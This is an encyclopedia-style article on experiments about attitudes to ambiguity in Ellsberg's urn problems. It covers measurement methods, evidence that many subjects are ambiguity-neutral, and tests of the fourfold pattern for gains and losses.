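# Ambiguity-neutral and ambiguity-seeking behaviour in Ellsberg experiments

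## Ellsberg's bets and how attitudes to ambiguity are measured

In decision theory, ambiguity is uncertainty in which the probabilities are unknown or only partly known. Risk is uncertainty in which they are known, as when someone draws a ball from an urn of 50 red and 50 black balls. In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961), the American decision theorist Daniel Ellsberg predicted that most people would rather bet on known probabilities than on unknown ones, even when they had no reason to think the unknown ones were worse. Economists call this preference ambiguity aversion. It became a textbook finding, and theorists have developed many models to fit it. Yet in many later experiments most subjects were indifferent between the two kinds of bet, and in some conditions most preferred the unknown probabilities.

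Ellsberg challenged subjective expected utility, the theory that the statistician Leonard Savage set out in 1954. Savage proved that anyone whose choices obey a few consistency axioms acts as if they had given every event one probability, with the probabilities of mutually exclusive events adding up in the ordinary way, and then picked the option with the highest expected utility (the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by those probabilities). The probabilities are personal, so two people can disagree about a horse's chance of winning. But each acts as if they had a specific number in mind, so the theory doesn't distinguish between known and unknown probabilities. Camerer and Weber (1992), in *Recent Developments in Modeling Preferences*, a survey of the field, call the distinction "pointless" within Savage's theory, because a person's own probabilities are never unknown to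 that person.

### The two-colour problem

Ellsberg asks the reader to imagine two urns, each with 100 balls. Urn I contains red and black balls in a ratio unknown to the reader, anything from 0 to 100 reds. Urn II contains exactly 50 of each. The reader bets on the colour of a ball drawn from one of the urns and wins $100 if the bet is correct.

He then asks four questions. The first two are whether you would rather bet on red or black from Urn I, and on red or black from Urn II. Most people are indifferent in both cases. The third is whether you would rather bet on red from Urn I or red from Urn II, and the fourth is the same choice for black. He reports that the majority choose Urn II both times.

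That pair of answers fits no set of probabilities. With the prize fixed, a person who maximises expected utility always takes the bet with the higher chance of winning, however they feel about money. So the answers translate directly:

- Red from Urn II over red from Urn I means P(red II) > P(red I).
- Black from Urn II over black from Urn I means P(black II) > P(black I).

Adding the two lines gives 1 > 1, because each urn contains only red and black balls and so each side sums to 1.

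Pessimism about the mix in Urn I can't explain a preference for Urn II on both colours, because someone who suspects that Urn I is short of reds should want to bet on black from it. Preferring Urn I both times also leads to a contradiction (1 < 1), and Ellsberg noted that a small minority had this preference. Savage's theory allows a person to be indifferent throughout, or to prefer Urn I for one colour and Urn II for the other.

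Ellsberg let people first draw two balls from Urn I, one of which turned out red and the other black, to answer the possible objection that total ignorance about an urn is odd and invites erratic answers. People then became somewhat less reluctant to bet on Urn I, but they would still pay much less for it than for Urn II.

### The three-colour problem

The better-known version needs only one urn, with 90 balls. Thirty are red. The other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown mix. There are four bets:

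| Bet | Red (30) | Black | Yellow | Balls that win |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | $100 | $0 | $0 | exactly 30 |
| II | $0 | $100 | $0 | 0 to 60 |
| III | $100 | $0 | $100 | 30 to 90 |
| IV | $0 | $100 | $100 | exactly 60 |

The person chooses between I and II, and then between III and IV. Ellsberg reported that people very often choose I and IV, the two bets with a known number of winning balls.

If the utility of $100 is 1 and the utility of $0 is 0, the expected utility of a bet is its probability of winning. Choosing I over II then means P(red) > P(black). Choosing IV over III means P(black) + P(yellow) > P(red) + P(yellow). Subtracting P(yellow) from both sides gives P(black) > P(red), which contradicts the first inequality. People less often choose II and III, which leads to a contradiction by the same algebra.

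The violated axiom is the sure-thing principle, Savage's second postulate. Under this principle, if two options pay the same amount in some event, the size of that payment should not affect the choice between them. Bets I and II both pay nothing on yellow, while III and IV both pay $100 on yellow. On the other colours, III pays the same as I, and IV the same as II, so anyone who prefers I to II should also prefer III to IV.

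Ellsberg's explanation was that people respond both to how likely an event seems and to a quality he called ambiguity, which depends on the "amount, type, reliability and 'unanimity' of information". A person can judge black and red equally likely and still feel that the judgement about black is based on very little information.

Ellsberg described his evidence as a large number of responses collected under "absolutely nonexperimental conditions". The $100 was imaginary, and the respondents he named were eminent theorists. Paul Samuelson and Gerard Debreu kept to the axioms, or said they would. Jacob Marschak broke them "cheerfully, even with gusto", and Savage himself broke them when Ellsberg last tested him. These responses are reasonable evidence that thoughtful people could see the conflict with the axioms and still stand by their choices, which is what Ellsberg most wanted to show, but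 they are weak evidence about what share of ordinary subjects would choose that way for real money. Ellsberg said in a footnote that controlled experiments were the way to find out.

### Three attitudes and a way to measure them

Suppose a risky bet and an ambiguous bet offer the same prize, and a person thinks they are equally likely to win. The person is ambiguity-averse if they prefer the risky bet, ambiguity-neutral if they are indifferent, and ambiguity-seeking if they prefer the ambiguous one. Subjective expected utility allows only neutrality. Kahn and Sarin, in *Modeling Ambiguity in Decisions Under Uncertainty*, used the term "ambiguity indifferent" instead of "ambiguity-neutral". Charness, Karni and Levin (2012), in *Ambiguity Attitudes*, added a category for incoherent choosers, whose choices fit none of the three attitudes. Most earlier designs could not detect such people.

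A choice between an ambiguous bet and a known one shows a subject's attitude to ambiguity only if the subject thinks the two are equally likely to win. In an Ellsberg urn, a subject who doesn't mind which colour they bet on presumably thinks the colours equally likely. Elsewhere the experimenter has to check. In a 1991 study that Camerer and Weber describe, Heath and Tversky told subjects that a probability was around 0.01 and then asked whether it was above, below or exactly 0.01. Three quarters said above. If one of them takes the ambiguous bet over a known 1% chance, they may be acting on that belief rather than seeking ambiguity.

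The cleanest measure of attitude to ambiguity is the matching probability, the known chance of a prize that a subject finds as good as the ambiguous bet. For example, a subject might choose between a bet that pays $10 if a ball from Urn I is red and the same bet on Urn II, where the number of reds is known and varies across choices. If the subject prefers Urn II when it has 50 reds out of 100, prefers Urn I when Urn II has 30, and is indifferent when Urn II has 40, the matching probability of red is 0.40.

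That number alone does not show aversion, because the subject might believe that Urn I has about 40 reds. So the experimenter repeats the exercise with black. If black comes out at 0.60, the two numbers sum to 1, and the subject is neutral and believes the urn has somewhat more black than red. If black also comes out at 0.40, the sum is 0.80 and the subject is averse, giving up ten percentage points of winning chance on each bet to avoid the unknown mix. Two answers of 0.55 would sum to 1.10, which indicates ambiguity seeking.

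The method has a further advantage, which is that attitudes to risk cancel out. Write p for the subject's probability of red in Urn I and m for the matching probability. Under subjective expected utility, indifference means

p·u($10) + (1 − p)·u($0) = m·u($10) + (1 − m)·u($0),

and this holds only if m = p, whatever the utility function u looks like. A timid subject and a reckless one with the same beliefs give the same answer.

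### Five formats and one payment rule

Experimenters have several ways of getting at these attitudes.

Ellsberg's own format is the single choice, in which subjects pick one of two bets. Subjects understand it immediately, but it shows only the direction of a preference, not its strength. Unless "indifferent" is an allowed answer, an ambiguity-neutral subject still has to pick a bet, and the experimenter may record an arbitrary choice as an attitude to ambiguity.

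A choice list puts many such choices on one sheet and changes the known probability from row to row. Charness and colleagues used six envelopes of 36 slips each, with the number of red slips rising from 9 to 14 and the rest green or blue in an unknown mix. Subjects picked a colour for each envelope. An ambiguity-neutral subject switches to red once there are more than 12 red slips (a third of the total), an averse subject switches earlier, and a seeking subject still picks green or blue at 13.

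A titration is a series of choices in which each answer determines the next question. Binmore, Stewart and Voorhoeve (2012), in *How much ambiguity aversion?*, used one to study the three-colour problem, with decks of cards instead of urns. A subject who preferred black to red when red had a probability of 1/3 was next offered the same choice with red at 5/12. If the subject then chose red, the next choice had red at 3/8. Three answers narrowed the probability of red at which the subject was indifferent between the two colours to one of eight intervals between 0 and 1/2.

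To measure attitudes to ambiguity with prices, the experimenter asks for the sure sum that the subject finds as good as the bet (its certainty equivalent), or for the lowest price at which the subject would sell it, and compares the answers for the ambiguous and risky bets. Few people price two bets identically, so researchers have to decide how small a difference to treat as indifference. Camerer and Weber report that Cohen, Jaffray and Said, in a 1985 experiment with prizes of 10 French francs, counted subjects as indifferent when the two sums differed by only half a franc.

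In portfolio choice, the subject divides a budget among assets, each of which pays only if a particular colour comes up. Suppose one colour has a known probability and the other two do not. A subject who buys equal amounts of the two ambiguous colours, even when one is cheaper, makes the payoff independent of the unknown mix, as an ambiguity-averse person would want.

Most of these formats collect many answers from each subject, and paying for every one is expensive. Experimenters therefore usually use the random incentive system, in which a subject makes all the choices but is paid for only one, drawn at random. In the sessions that Charness and colleagues ran, a die selected the row, and a correct colour from that row's envelope won $10. Because any choice might be the one that pays, subjects have a reason to take each one seriously, provided that they treat it as if it were the only one.

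### The early record

Before Ellsberg's 1961 article came out, John Chipman had run a similar experiment using boxes of broken matches instead of urns. His ten subjects could bet on a box known to hold 50 heads and 50 stems, or on a box of unknown mix from which a sample had shown five of each. According to Camerer and Weber, 70% preferred the known box. Ellsberg cited the result as strong support, though the sample was small.

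Becker and Brownson followed in 1964 with the first study built directly on Ellsberg's problems. They screened their subjects with the two-colour problem. About half were ambiguity-averse, and only they went on to the main experiment, where they chose between urns in ten pairs and one choice was drawn at random and played for $1. As Camerer and Weber summarise the results, these subjects always picked the less ambiguous urn. On average they gave up 72% of the bet's expected value, or about 36 cents out of 50, to swap an urn with anywhere from 0 to 100 reds for one with exactly 50. They gave up 28% when the ambiguous urn was known to have between 40 and 60 reds. These averages cover only people selected for ambiguity aversion. If the rejected half would have paid nothing to avoid the 0-to-100 urn, the average across everyone screened would be about 18 cents.

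MacCrimmon (1968), in *Descriptive and Normative Implications of the Decision-Theory Postulates*, got very different results from 35 business executives. They worked through three Ellsberg problems, some with chance devices and some with natural events such as a change in a stock price or the level of GNP. Only 10%, or three or four people, showed Ellsberg's pattern. Yet almost half of the same executives were ambiguity-averse when choosing between investing in countries with historical frequencies and countries without them. So even in this small group, the responses depended on how the experimenter presented the problem.

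Students behaved more like Ellsberg's majority. In 1974 Slovic and Tversky gave the three-colour problem to 49 of them, after each had read one statement explaining the appeal of avoiding ambiguity and another explaining Savage's sure-thing principle. Most found the case for avoiding ambiguity more compelling, and 80% made the paradoxical choices. The statements were meant to give the sure-thing principle a fair hearing, but they also gave every subject an argument for violating it. Two years later Yates and Zukowski had subjects choose between three urns and set selling prices for them. One urn held five red and five blue chips, one had a number of reds that the experimenters had drawn from 0 to 10 with equal probability, and one had a wholly unknown mix. Subjects liked the unknown urn least and priced it lowest.

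In 1979 MacCrimmon returned to the question with Stig Larsson, asking how much known probability people would give up to avoid the ambiguous colours. With the chance of red at its usual 1/3, 15 of their 19 subjects made Ellsberg's choices. When it fell to 1/4, only 6 did. Camerer and Weber read the drop as a premium of 5 to 10 percentage points. Having fewer red balls also means having more black and yellow ones. If 25 of 100 balls are red, an even split of the rest gives 37.5 black, so a subject who still bets on red is turning down an apparently much better chance. That 6 of 19 did so shows considerable aversion to ambiguity, but most of those who made Ellsberg's choices at 1/3 no longer did at 1/4, so they would give up only a modest amount of probability to avoid it.

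In 1992 Camerer and Weber ranked the replication of Ellsberg's result first among the field's established facts. The first supporting study they list is Becker and Brownson's. They don't include MacCrimmon's study of executives in that list, and cite it only under the headings for resistance to persuasion and bets on natural events.

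## Ambiguity neutrality and the experiments that found it in most subjects

Half of the people Becker and Brownson screened did not show Ellsberg's pattern, and neither did nine in ten of MacCrimmon's executives. These subjects may not all have been ambiguity-neutral, because indifference between known and unknown odds is only one of several reasons a subject might not appear averse to ambiguity.

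A neutral subject who thinks black has a 1/3 chance values a bet on black as much as a bet with a known 1/3 chance, and would prefer a known 34% chance to it. A weakly averse subject might give up one percentage point of winning chance to avoid the unknown mix, but not five. If the known probabilities move in five-point steps, the experimenter will record this person as neutral. Some subjects answer at random because they are bored or confused, and a few of them will be classed as neutral by chance. An incoherent subject might bet on red when an envelope holds 10 red slips and against red when it holds 13. Random answering can produce such choices, but so can following a rule the experimenter never thought of.

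### Why a single choice can't identify a neutral subject

Ellsberg's own format is the worst at distinguishing neutral subjects from others. Suppose that everyone in a population is neutral, thinks the colours equally likely and picks an urn at random for each of Ellsberg's two questions (which urn for red, which urn for black). A quarter will choose the known urn both times, which is Ellsberg's pattern. Another quarter will choose the unknown urn both times, and half will choose each urn once. An experimenter would therefore classify 25% as ambiguity-averse, although nobody in the population is. If a slight habit leads people to choose the known urn 70% of the time, the figure rises to 49%.

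Inattentive subjects produce the same 25% as neutral subjects who choose at random. Choosing the known urn twice also doesn't distinguish someone who would pay one cent to avoid the unknown urn from someone who would pay forty. An "indifferent" box on the answer sheet helps only if indifferent subjects tick it, and they lose nothing by ticking another box.

The remedy is to shift the odds or the prizes so that a neutral person would prefer the unknown urn. Binmore and colleagues describe a 2009 experiment by Liu and Colman in which subjects could bet on red from an urn with a known 1/2 chance or, for a somewhat larger prize, on red from an urn with an unknown mix of red and green. A majority still chose the known urn, so arbitrary tie-breaking can't fully explain Ellsberg's result. But a subject who believed the unknown urn held mostly green balls would also have turned it down, without any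 aversion to ambiguity. To rule that out, the experimenter has to observe more than one choice from the same person or let the person pick the colour.

### Six envelopes and 272 students

Charness and colleagues had 272 students at the University of California, Santa Barbara, each work through six envelopes of 36 slips. The students could bet on red, green or blue each time.

If R of the 36 slips are red, the other 36 − R are green or blue. A subject with no reason to favour either green or blue expects half of those, (36 − R)/2, to be green. Red is a better bet than green when R > (36 − R)/2, that is, when R > 12.

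| Red slips | Chance of red | Chance of green (or of blue), if equally likely | Neutral subject bets on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 25.0% | 37.5% | green or blue |
| 10 | 27.8% | 36.1% | green or blue |
| 11 | 30.6% | 34.7% | green or blue |
| 12 | 33.3% | 33.3% | any colour |
| 13 | 36.1% | 31.9% | red |
| 14 | 38.9% | 30.6% | red |

A subject who thinks green and blue are unequal will bet on whichever they think is more common, and will give it a higher chance than the one in the third column. So nobody who maximises subjective expected utility bets on red at 11 slips or fewer, whatever they believe about the mix, and a subject who bets on red there is a convincing case of ambiguity aversion. The evidence for ambiguity seeking is weaker, because someone convinced that green outnumbers red will keep betting on green at 13 red slips and will look ambiguity-seeking while being neutral. Charness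 and his co-authors concede this in a footnote to the published version, *Ambiguity attitudes and social interactions* (2013).

The experimenters counted subjects as averse if they began betting on red at 9, 10 or 11 slips and stayed with it through 14. Neutral subjects bet on green or blue from 9 to 11 and on red at 13 and 14. Seeking subjects still avoided red at 13, and everyone else was classed as incoherent. Of the students, 164 (60.2%) were neutral, 32 (11.8%) were seeking, 22 (8.1%) were averse and about 19.5% were incoherent. In a separate experiment with 132 students, the experimenters chose the alternative colour, and the averse share was higher, at about 24%.

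Random answering can't explain the neutral majority. A subject who picks one of the three colours at random in every row has about a 3% chance of looking neutral, which requires avoiding red three times in a row and then betting on it twice, with probability (2/3)³ × (1/3)². The same subject has about a 1% chance of looking averse, a 13% chance of looking seeking and an 83% chance of looking incoherent. About 65 students guessing in every row would produce the whole incoherent group. They would also add about nine people to the seeking group, more than a quarter of it, but only two to the neutral group, so noise in this design makes neutrality look rarer than it is.

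Weak aversion is a more serious worry. A subject who bets on green when 11 slips are red has turned down a 30.6% chance for one they probably put at 34.7%, so they could still have an aversion of less than about four percentage points. The published version acknowledges this, crediting Luca Rigotti with the point, and suggests using 90 slips, or 37. With 37 slips, 12 of them red, red has a 32.4% chance and each of the other colours 33.8%, so no row is an exact tie.

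The choices their students made at 12 red slips also help separate neutrality from weak aversion, because a bet on red there avoids ambiguity without lowering the chance of winning. Anyone with even the slightest aversion should take it. Of the 164 neutral students, 82 bet on red and 82 on green or blue. The green and blue bets are hard to square with any aversion, unless those students thought their colour was the more common one. If truly neutral people spread themselves evenly over three equal bets, those 82 imply another 41 neutral students among the ones who chose red, and leave 41 who were weakly averse. That would make 45% of the sample neutral and 23% averse. If all 82 students who chose red were weakly averse, the neutral share would be at its lowest, 30%, with 38% averse. The researchers see the red bets as possible evidence of slight aversion. They also note that red may simply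 stand out, because the other two colours form a single non-red group, in which case half of a neutral group might well choose it.

The 60% is therefore a reliable estimate of the share of people with little or no aversion, but a less reliable estimate of the share with none. This matters less than it might seem for comparisons with older results, because Camerer and Weber put the premium in MacCrimmon and Larsson's experiment at 5 to 10 percentage points, and aversion of that size would have shown up in the Santa Barbara envelopes. Most of the averse students were strongly averse. Sixteen bet on red with only 9 red slips, accepting a 25% chance of winning when another colour would have given them 37.5% under an even split. If mild aversion were common and tailed off gradually, we would expect more people to start betting on red at 10 or 11 red slips, but only a handful did.

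### Talking it over with a partner

After collecting the sheets and paying out, the experimenters announced a surprise second stage. They paired neutral students with non-neutral ones where possible, gave each pair five minutes to discuss the six envelopes, and then had each student fill in a new sheet alone. In some sessions they added $1.25 to the $10 prize if the two sheets matched in all six rows.

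The reward for agreement was meant to be large enough to get subjects to argue their case, but too small to get them to give up their own choice. A neutral subject who switches from green to red at 11 slips cuts their chance of winning from 12.5 in 36 to 11 in 36. To make up for that, the prize would have to be 12.5/11, or 1.136, times as large, but $11.25 is only 1.125 times $10.

That calculation treats each row separately, but the bonus required partners to match on all six rows and then applied to whichever row the die selected. If a neutral student's partner bets on red from 11 slips up, the student can match by changing one row, which raises the prize in all six. The student's expected winnings then rise from about $3.61 to $3.98. So some of the agreement in the bonus sessions probably came from students trying to earn more, not from persuasion.

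Agreement rose from 30.5% of pairs without the bonus to 84.0% with it. Part of that must be harmless coordination, since two neutral students who had circled green and blue respectively could match at no cost. The attitudes themselves moved much less:

| Attitude | Before discussion | After, no bonus | After, with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 60.2% | 65.2% | 68.7% |
| Averse | 8.1% | 9.3% | 11.3% |
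| Seeking | 11.8% | 9.3% | 4.7% |
| Incoherent | 19.5% | 16.1% | 15.3% |

In pairs of a neutral and a seeking student, 22 seeking students became neutral and 9 neutral ones became seeking, a difference that would rarely arise by chance. Incoherent students also became neutral more often than neutral students became incoherent (28 against 18), but that difference isn't significant at the 5% level. Neutral and averse students persuaded each other about equally often, with 9 averse students becoming neutral and 10 neutral ones becoming averse.

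Charness and colleagues conclude that neutrality is the more persuasive attitude, and that preferences which seem "less sensible" tend to fade under discussion. Neutral students do have a good argument. With 12 red slips, a student who tosses a coin to choose between green and blue has exactly a 1/3 chance of winning whatever the mix, so there is no point in paying to avoid those colours. But this is an argument against ambiguity aversion, which held up under discussion. Charness and colleagues also claim in the published abstract that neutral subjects persuaded averse ones "to a lesser extent", but they report in a footnote to the same article that there was no significant tendency in those pairs. The subjects who did change their answers were in the seeking and incoherent groups, which are also the groups that random answering fills. Some of those students may only have needed a second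 look at the sheet, and the experiment had no comparison group that filled it in twice without a partner.

### Two indifference points instead of one

Binmore, Stewart and Voorhoeve set out to test a particular theory of ambiguity aversion and found less aversion than they had expected. In their card version of the three-colour problem, black and white were the colours in unknown mix. For each subject, the titration narrowed down two probabilities of red, r1 and r2. At r1 the subject is indifferent between betting on red and betting on black, and at r2 between betting on "black or white" and betting on "red or white".

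Savage's sure-thing principle requires r1 = r2, since white wins under both two-colour bets and so should not affect the choice between them. Under the stronger principle of insufficient reason, usually credited to Laplace, a person with no reason to think black more likely than white should treat them as equally likely, so r1 and r2 must both be 1/3.

Under the maximin criterion, a person judges every bet by the worst mix of cards that the known facts allow. There may be no black cards, so a bet on black is worth nothing, and the subject prefers red as soon as the deck contains any red. Hence r1 = 0. There may also be no white cards, so a bet on "red or white" is worth only R, the probability of red. A bet on "black or white" is worth 1 − R whatever the mix of black and white. The two bets are equal when R is 1/2, so r2 = 1/2.

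The economist Leonid Hurwicz's criterion, which the three had wanted to test, lies between these. It values a bet at a weighted average of its best and worst cases, with weight h on the best. A bet on black is worth h(1 − R), which equals R when R = h/(1 + h). A bet on "red or white" is worth (1 − h)R + h, which equals 1 − R when R = (1 − h)/(2 − h).

| Principle | r1 | r2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sure-thing principle | any value | the same value |
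| Insufficient reason | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Maximin | 0 | 1/2 |
| Hurwicz, h = 1/4 | 0.20 | 0.43 |
| Hurwicz, h = 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

An ambiguity-averse subject has r1 below r2. The three researchers called the aversion strong if r1 was below 1/3 and r2 was above 1/3. Since h = 1/2 gives the same answers as insufficient reason, only a clearly pessimistic h could support Hurwicz.

Each subject made 24 choices, and the computer picked two of them to play for money. To show that nobody was rigging the decks, an experimenter counted out the cards for a practice bet in front of everyone, a machine shuffled them, and a subject turned over the third card from the top.

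The researchers ran the experiment three times. Version 1, at Harvard, described the two-colour bets as "not-red wins" and "not-black wins". Subjects showed so little ambiguity aversion that the researchers suspected the wording, so Version 2, with 76 subjects at University College London, used "black and white" and "red and white" instead. The answers changed significantly, but either the new wording or the change in subjects could have been the cause, since the London subjects were on average about seven years younger and more often students. Version 3, also in London, removed the paired questions about black and white, which might have let subjects use the random payment as a hedge. The answers to Versions 2 and 3 were statistically indistinguishable.

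About a third of all observations fell where the principle of insufficient reason predicts. With eight possible intervals each for r1 and r2, there are 64 possible results, and the researchers counted the four that touch the point (1/3, 1/3) as neutral. If subjects had chosen by tossing coins, 6% of observations would have fallen in those four. Maximin was the only theory that predicted no better than coin-tossing, and the Hurwicz criterion had little support except with h near 1/2. Once the researchers set aside the results that approximately fitted the sure-thing principle, the ambiguity-averse regions held no more of the total than random choice would have produced.

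That last comparison is a strict test of aversion because observations near the neutral diagonal can't also fall in the averse regions. Aversion would have to be very common among the remaining subjects to beat a benchmark in which the whole population guesses. When the researchers also excluded the approximately neutral observations from the total, the averse regions contained significantly more of the remaining observations than chance would predict in both London versions. So a minority of the Londoners were averse.

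### How much of the neutrality is coarse measurement and noise?

The neutral squares in this experiment cover any r1 and r2 between 2/7 and 3/8 (28.6% to 37.5%), so a subject with r1 at 0.30 and r2 at 0.36 counts as neutral despite giving up several points to avoid ambiguity. As with the Santa Barbara envelopes, the coarse measure hides mild ambiguity aversion and mild ambiguity seeking.

Noise works in the other direction, and a model that Binmore and colleagues fitted can be used to estimate by how much. It assumes that every subject's true preferences satisfy r1 = r2, with values clustered around 0.31, but that subjects sometimes give the wrong answer. With an 18% error rate in both directions, and so no aversion, Binmore and colleagues could reject the model at the 10% level but not at the 5% level. The model fitted better with a slight tilt towards aversion, where subjects gave the right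 answer 90% of the time when it was the ambiguity-averse one and 80% when it was the ambiguity-seeking one.

Suppose a subject's true indifference point is close to 1/3 and each answer has an 18% chance of error. An error on the first question does no harm, because the next two answers lead back to an interval that touches 1/3. But the subject has to answer the second and third questions correctly for both r1 and r2, and the chance of that is 0.82⁴, or about 45%. More than half of the neutral subjects would therefore land outside the neutral squares. If this model is roughly right, most subjects could be close to neutral even though only a third of observations fall in those squares. However, the model assumes that the sure-thing principle describes people's true preferences.

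Binmore and his co-authors also argue that the usual tests for aversion are too lenient. On r1 alone, 53% of observations in Version 1, 68% in Version 2 and 73% in Version 3 would have looked strongly averse, the last slightly above the 60–70% they give as the usual finding. But half of all guessers would also have r1 below 1/3, and so would a neutral person who believes that black is a little rarer than white. On r2 alone the figures were 65%, 46% and 48%, so in London the subjects who looked averse when betting on one colour often did not when betting on two. The researchers want a subject to show aversion in both kinds of choice before calling them averse, which seems right if the aim is to predict what people will do elsewhere. They tentatively explain the gap by suggesting that a bet on black is obviously ambiguous, while it takes some thought to see that "black or white" has a known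 chance when neither colour does.

They also ran the experiment online, with subjects who earned almost nothing and spent about half as long on each choice. The online answers resembled those from the laboratory but were much noisier, which suggests that the error rate depends a good deal on how hard people try.

### Not significantly averse

Researchers who estimate ambiguity aversion often fit one set of preferences to everybody's choices. In *Heterogeneity of Ambiguity Preferences*, Stahl (2014) asked whether these average preferences describe any individual. He found that the "vast majority" of his participants were not significantly ambiguity-averse, and that the choices of a significant proportion fitted expected utility theory.

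This method classifies people differently from the envelope experiment, in a way that favours neutrality. Charness's students had to do something specific to qualify as neutral, and guessing rarely produced it. Here, a person counts as "not significantly averse" unless their choices are consistent enough to rule out neutrality, which is harder when the choices are noisier or fewer. For example, an averse subject might have a 70% chance of taking the known bet in each of 20 choices between equally good known and unknown bets. A standard one-sided test at the 5% level requires at least 15 known choices to classify the subject as averse, and this subject will make that many only 42% of the time. Most people with this degree of aversion would therefore count as not significantly averse. A model that allows for larger errors has the same effect, because it attributes more of each departure from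 neutrality to chance.

Ahn, Choi, Gale and colleagues (2014), in *Estimating ambiguity aversion in a portfolio choice experiment*, similarly could not reject subjective expected utility for a majority of subjects. Stahl's point about averages still holds despite this objection, since a typical person need not resemble the average one. But the share of people who are "not significantly averse" is an upper limit on the share who are neutral, and it also includes anyone who is ambiguity-seeking.

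Experimenters who sort every subject by a fixed rule tend to find that about half are neutral. *Ambiguity in Social Learning* (Sanchez, 2017) reports that Ivanov, in a 2011 experiment on games, classified 46% as neutral, 32% as seeking and the rest as averse. Sanchez's own Ellsberg-type test, part of an undergraduate thesis at Columbia University, found about 50% neutral and 35% averse. The number of subjects who fit no category depends on which attitudes the experimenter allows. Burghart, Epper and Fehr (2014), in *A "Risky" Perspective on Uncertainty*, found that only 120 of their 203 participants made choices that fitted a model with one constant attitude to ambiguity. Some of the other 83 may have been careless, but some may have had an attitude that changes with the odds. Kocher, Lahno and Trautmann point out that few of the hundreds of Ellsberg experiments have tested this possibility.

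Measuring people's errors is the cleanest way to avoid classifying error-prone people as ambiguity neutral. In *The Distribution and Relevance of Ambiguity Attitudes*, von Gaudecker, Wogrolly and Zimpelmann (2025) estimated the size of each person's errors alongside their ambiguity attitude, using almost 2,200 Dutch adults who chose between known chances and bets on a stock index. A bet that a €1,000 investment will grow at all should be valued at least as highly as a bet that it will grow to more than €1,100, because the first bet wins whenever the second does. Yet in any given wave of the survey, 55% of people made at least one error of this kind, valuing the less likely bet more highly.

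The three researchers then sorted people into four types, each with 20–30% of the sample. The first type behaved almost as they would with known probabilities. The second type was averse and the third leaned slightly towards seeking, and both reacted too weakly to changes in likelihood. The fourth type chose so erratically that their attitudes were hard to infer, and a researcher who tested only for significant aversion would probably have classed many of them as neutral. Near-neutral people thus made up about a quarter of these Dutch adults, against 60% of the students in Santa Barbara. The two groups faced very different bets, and the Dutch sample was much older (57 on average), so the gap doesn't show that either count is wrong.

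## Ambiguity seeking for unlikely gains and moderately likely losses

In nearly all the experiments so far, subjects had between a one-quarter and a two-thirds chance of winning a prize. They may feel differently about ambiguity when the prize is unlikely, or when the ambiguous event costs them money. Ellsberg raised this possibility in 2011, in a commentary for the fiftieth anniversary of his article. According to *Ambiguity aversion is the exception* (Kocher, Lahno and Trautmann, 2015), he suggested that experimenters may have found so much ambiguity aversion because they kept to moderately likely gains, as he had in his own examples.

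The idea was older than that. In the 1980s the psychologists Hillel Einhorn and Robin Hogarth argued that attitudes to ambiguity depend on how likely the event seems. By 2015 Stefan Trautmann and Gijs van de Kuilen had enough experiments to survey. Baillon, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring Ambiguity Attitudes for All (Natural) Events*, summarise what the survey found for gains: aversion is strongest for near-certain events, many people are neutral at moderate likelihoods, and seeking prevails for unlikely events. For losses the pattern seemed to run the other way round. Together the two halves make up the fourfold pattern:

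| | Unlikely (about 10%) | Moderately likely (about 50%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gain | ambiguity-seeking | ambiguity-averse |
| Loss | ambiguity-averse | ambiguity-seeking |

If the pattern holds, much of applied economics is wrong to assume ambiguity aversion. Economists have used it to explain why people stay out of the stock market and how much insurance they buy, and to work out how fast governments should cut carbon emissions. Unlike Ellsberg's urns, many of these problems involve losses or rare events.

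The evidence for the full pattern was thin, though. Kocher and colleagues list eight earlier studies that covered all four combinations. Five, with 411 subjects in total, reported the pattern, and the other three, with 555, did not. Only three of the eight used Ellsberg-type urns, and only one of those reported the pattern. It was an Ethiopian study with 157 subjects and real money. The other two, Einhorn and Hogarth's study of 274 Americans and a Dutch study of 258 subjects, used hypothetical choices.

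### Seven bets and 501 subjects

Kocher and colleagues tested all four combinations with the same bags of chips, questions and payment rule. They also added three bets that could end in a gain or a loss. Each of their 501 subjects faced only one of the seven bets, so an earlier question about gains could not have influenced anyone's answer about losses.

Subjects picked a personal colour from a list before they knew anything about the task. The ambiguous bag held 100 chips that a student assistant had drawn blind from a much larger bag. The chips came in two colours for the 50% bets and in up to ten colours for the 10% bets, so a subject with no reason to favour any colour would put the chance of drawing their own at 50% or 10%. Everyone received €20 at the start. Drawing a chip of their own colour won subjects another €20 in the gain treatments and lost them the initial €20 in the loss treatments.

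Subjects first made a single choice between the ambiguous bag and a bag with exactly 50 (or 10) red chips. They then filled in a list of nine such choices, all with the same ambiguous bag. The known chance rose down the list, from 25% to 65% in steps of five points for the 50% bets and from 1% to 25% in steps of three points for the 10% bets. The matching probability was the midpoint between the known chances in the two rows where a subject switched.

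They counted a subject as neutral if the switch came immediately before or after the row where the known chance was 50% (or 10%). So a neutral subject might still give up just under five percentage points (or three) to get the bag they preferred.

| Bet | Fourfold pattern predicts | Chose ambiguous bag, all subjects | Neutral on the list | Chose ambiguous bag, non-neutral subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
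| 50% chance of winning €20 | averse | 38.9% of 72 | 62.9% | 4 of 26 |
| 50% chance of losing €20 | seeking | 47.9% of 73 | 77.5% | 11 of 17 |
| 10% chance of winning €20 | seeking | 57.7% of 71 | 70.2% | 15 of 21 |
| 10% chance of losing €20 | averse | 63.0% of 73 | 66.7% | 7 of 25 |

Across all subjects, the results don't show the fourfold pattern. For 50% gains, subjects leaned towards the known bag, as in Ellsberg's problem. However, this preference was significant only at the 10% level in the direct choices, and the median matching probability was 0.48, just below the neutral value of 0.5. For 50% losses, subjects were indistinguishable from neutral. For 10% gains, the direct choices showed no significant preference, while the lists showed some ambiguity seeking. For 10% losses, where the pattern predicts aversion, a significant majority chose the ambiguous bag.

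Neutrality was the most common attitude in every case, and its share ranged from 62.9% to 82.4%, including the mixed bets. A nine-row list has ten possible switching points (counting "always" and "never"), two of which count as neutral, so random switching would produce a neutral share of only 20%.

### What dropping the neutral subjects does to the claim

The fourfold pattern appeared when the researchers dropped everyone they had classed as neutral. The remaining subjects' direct choices and lists leaned in the predicted direction in all four treatments. But only 16 to 26 people remained per treatment, fewer than a third of the subjects who faced these four bets.

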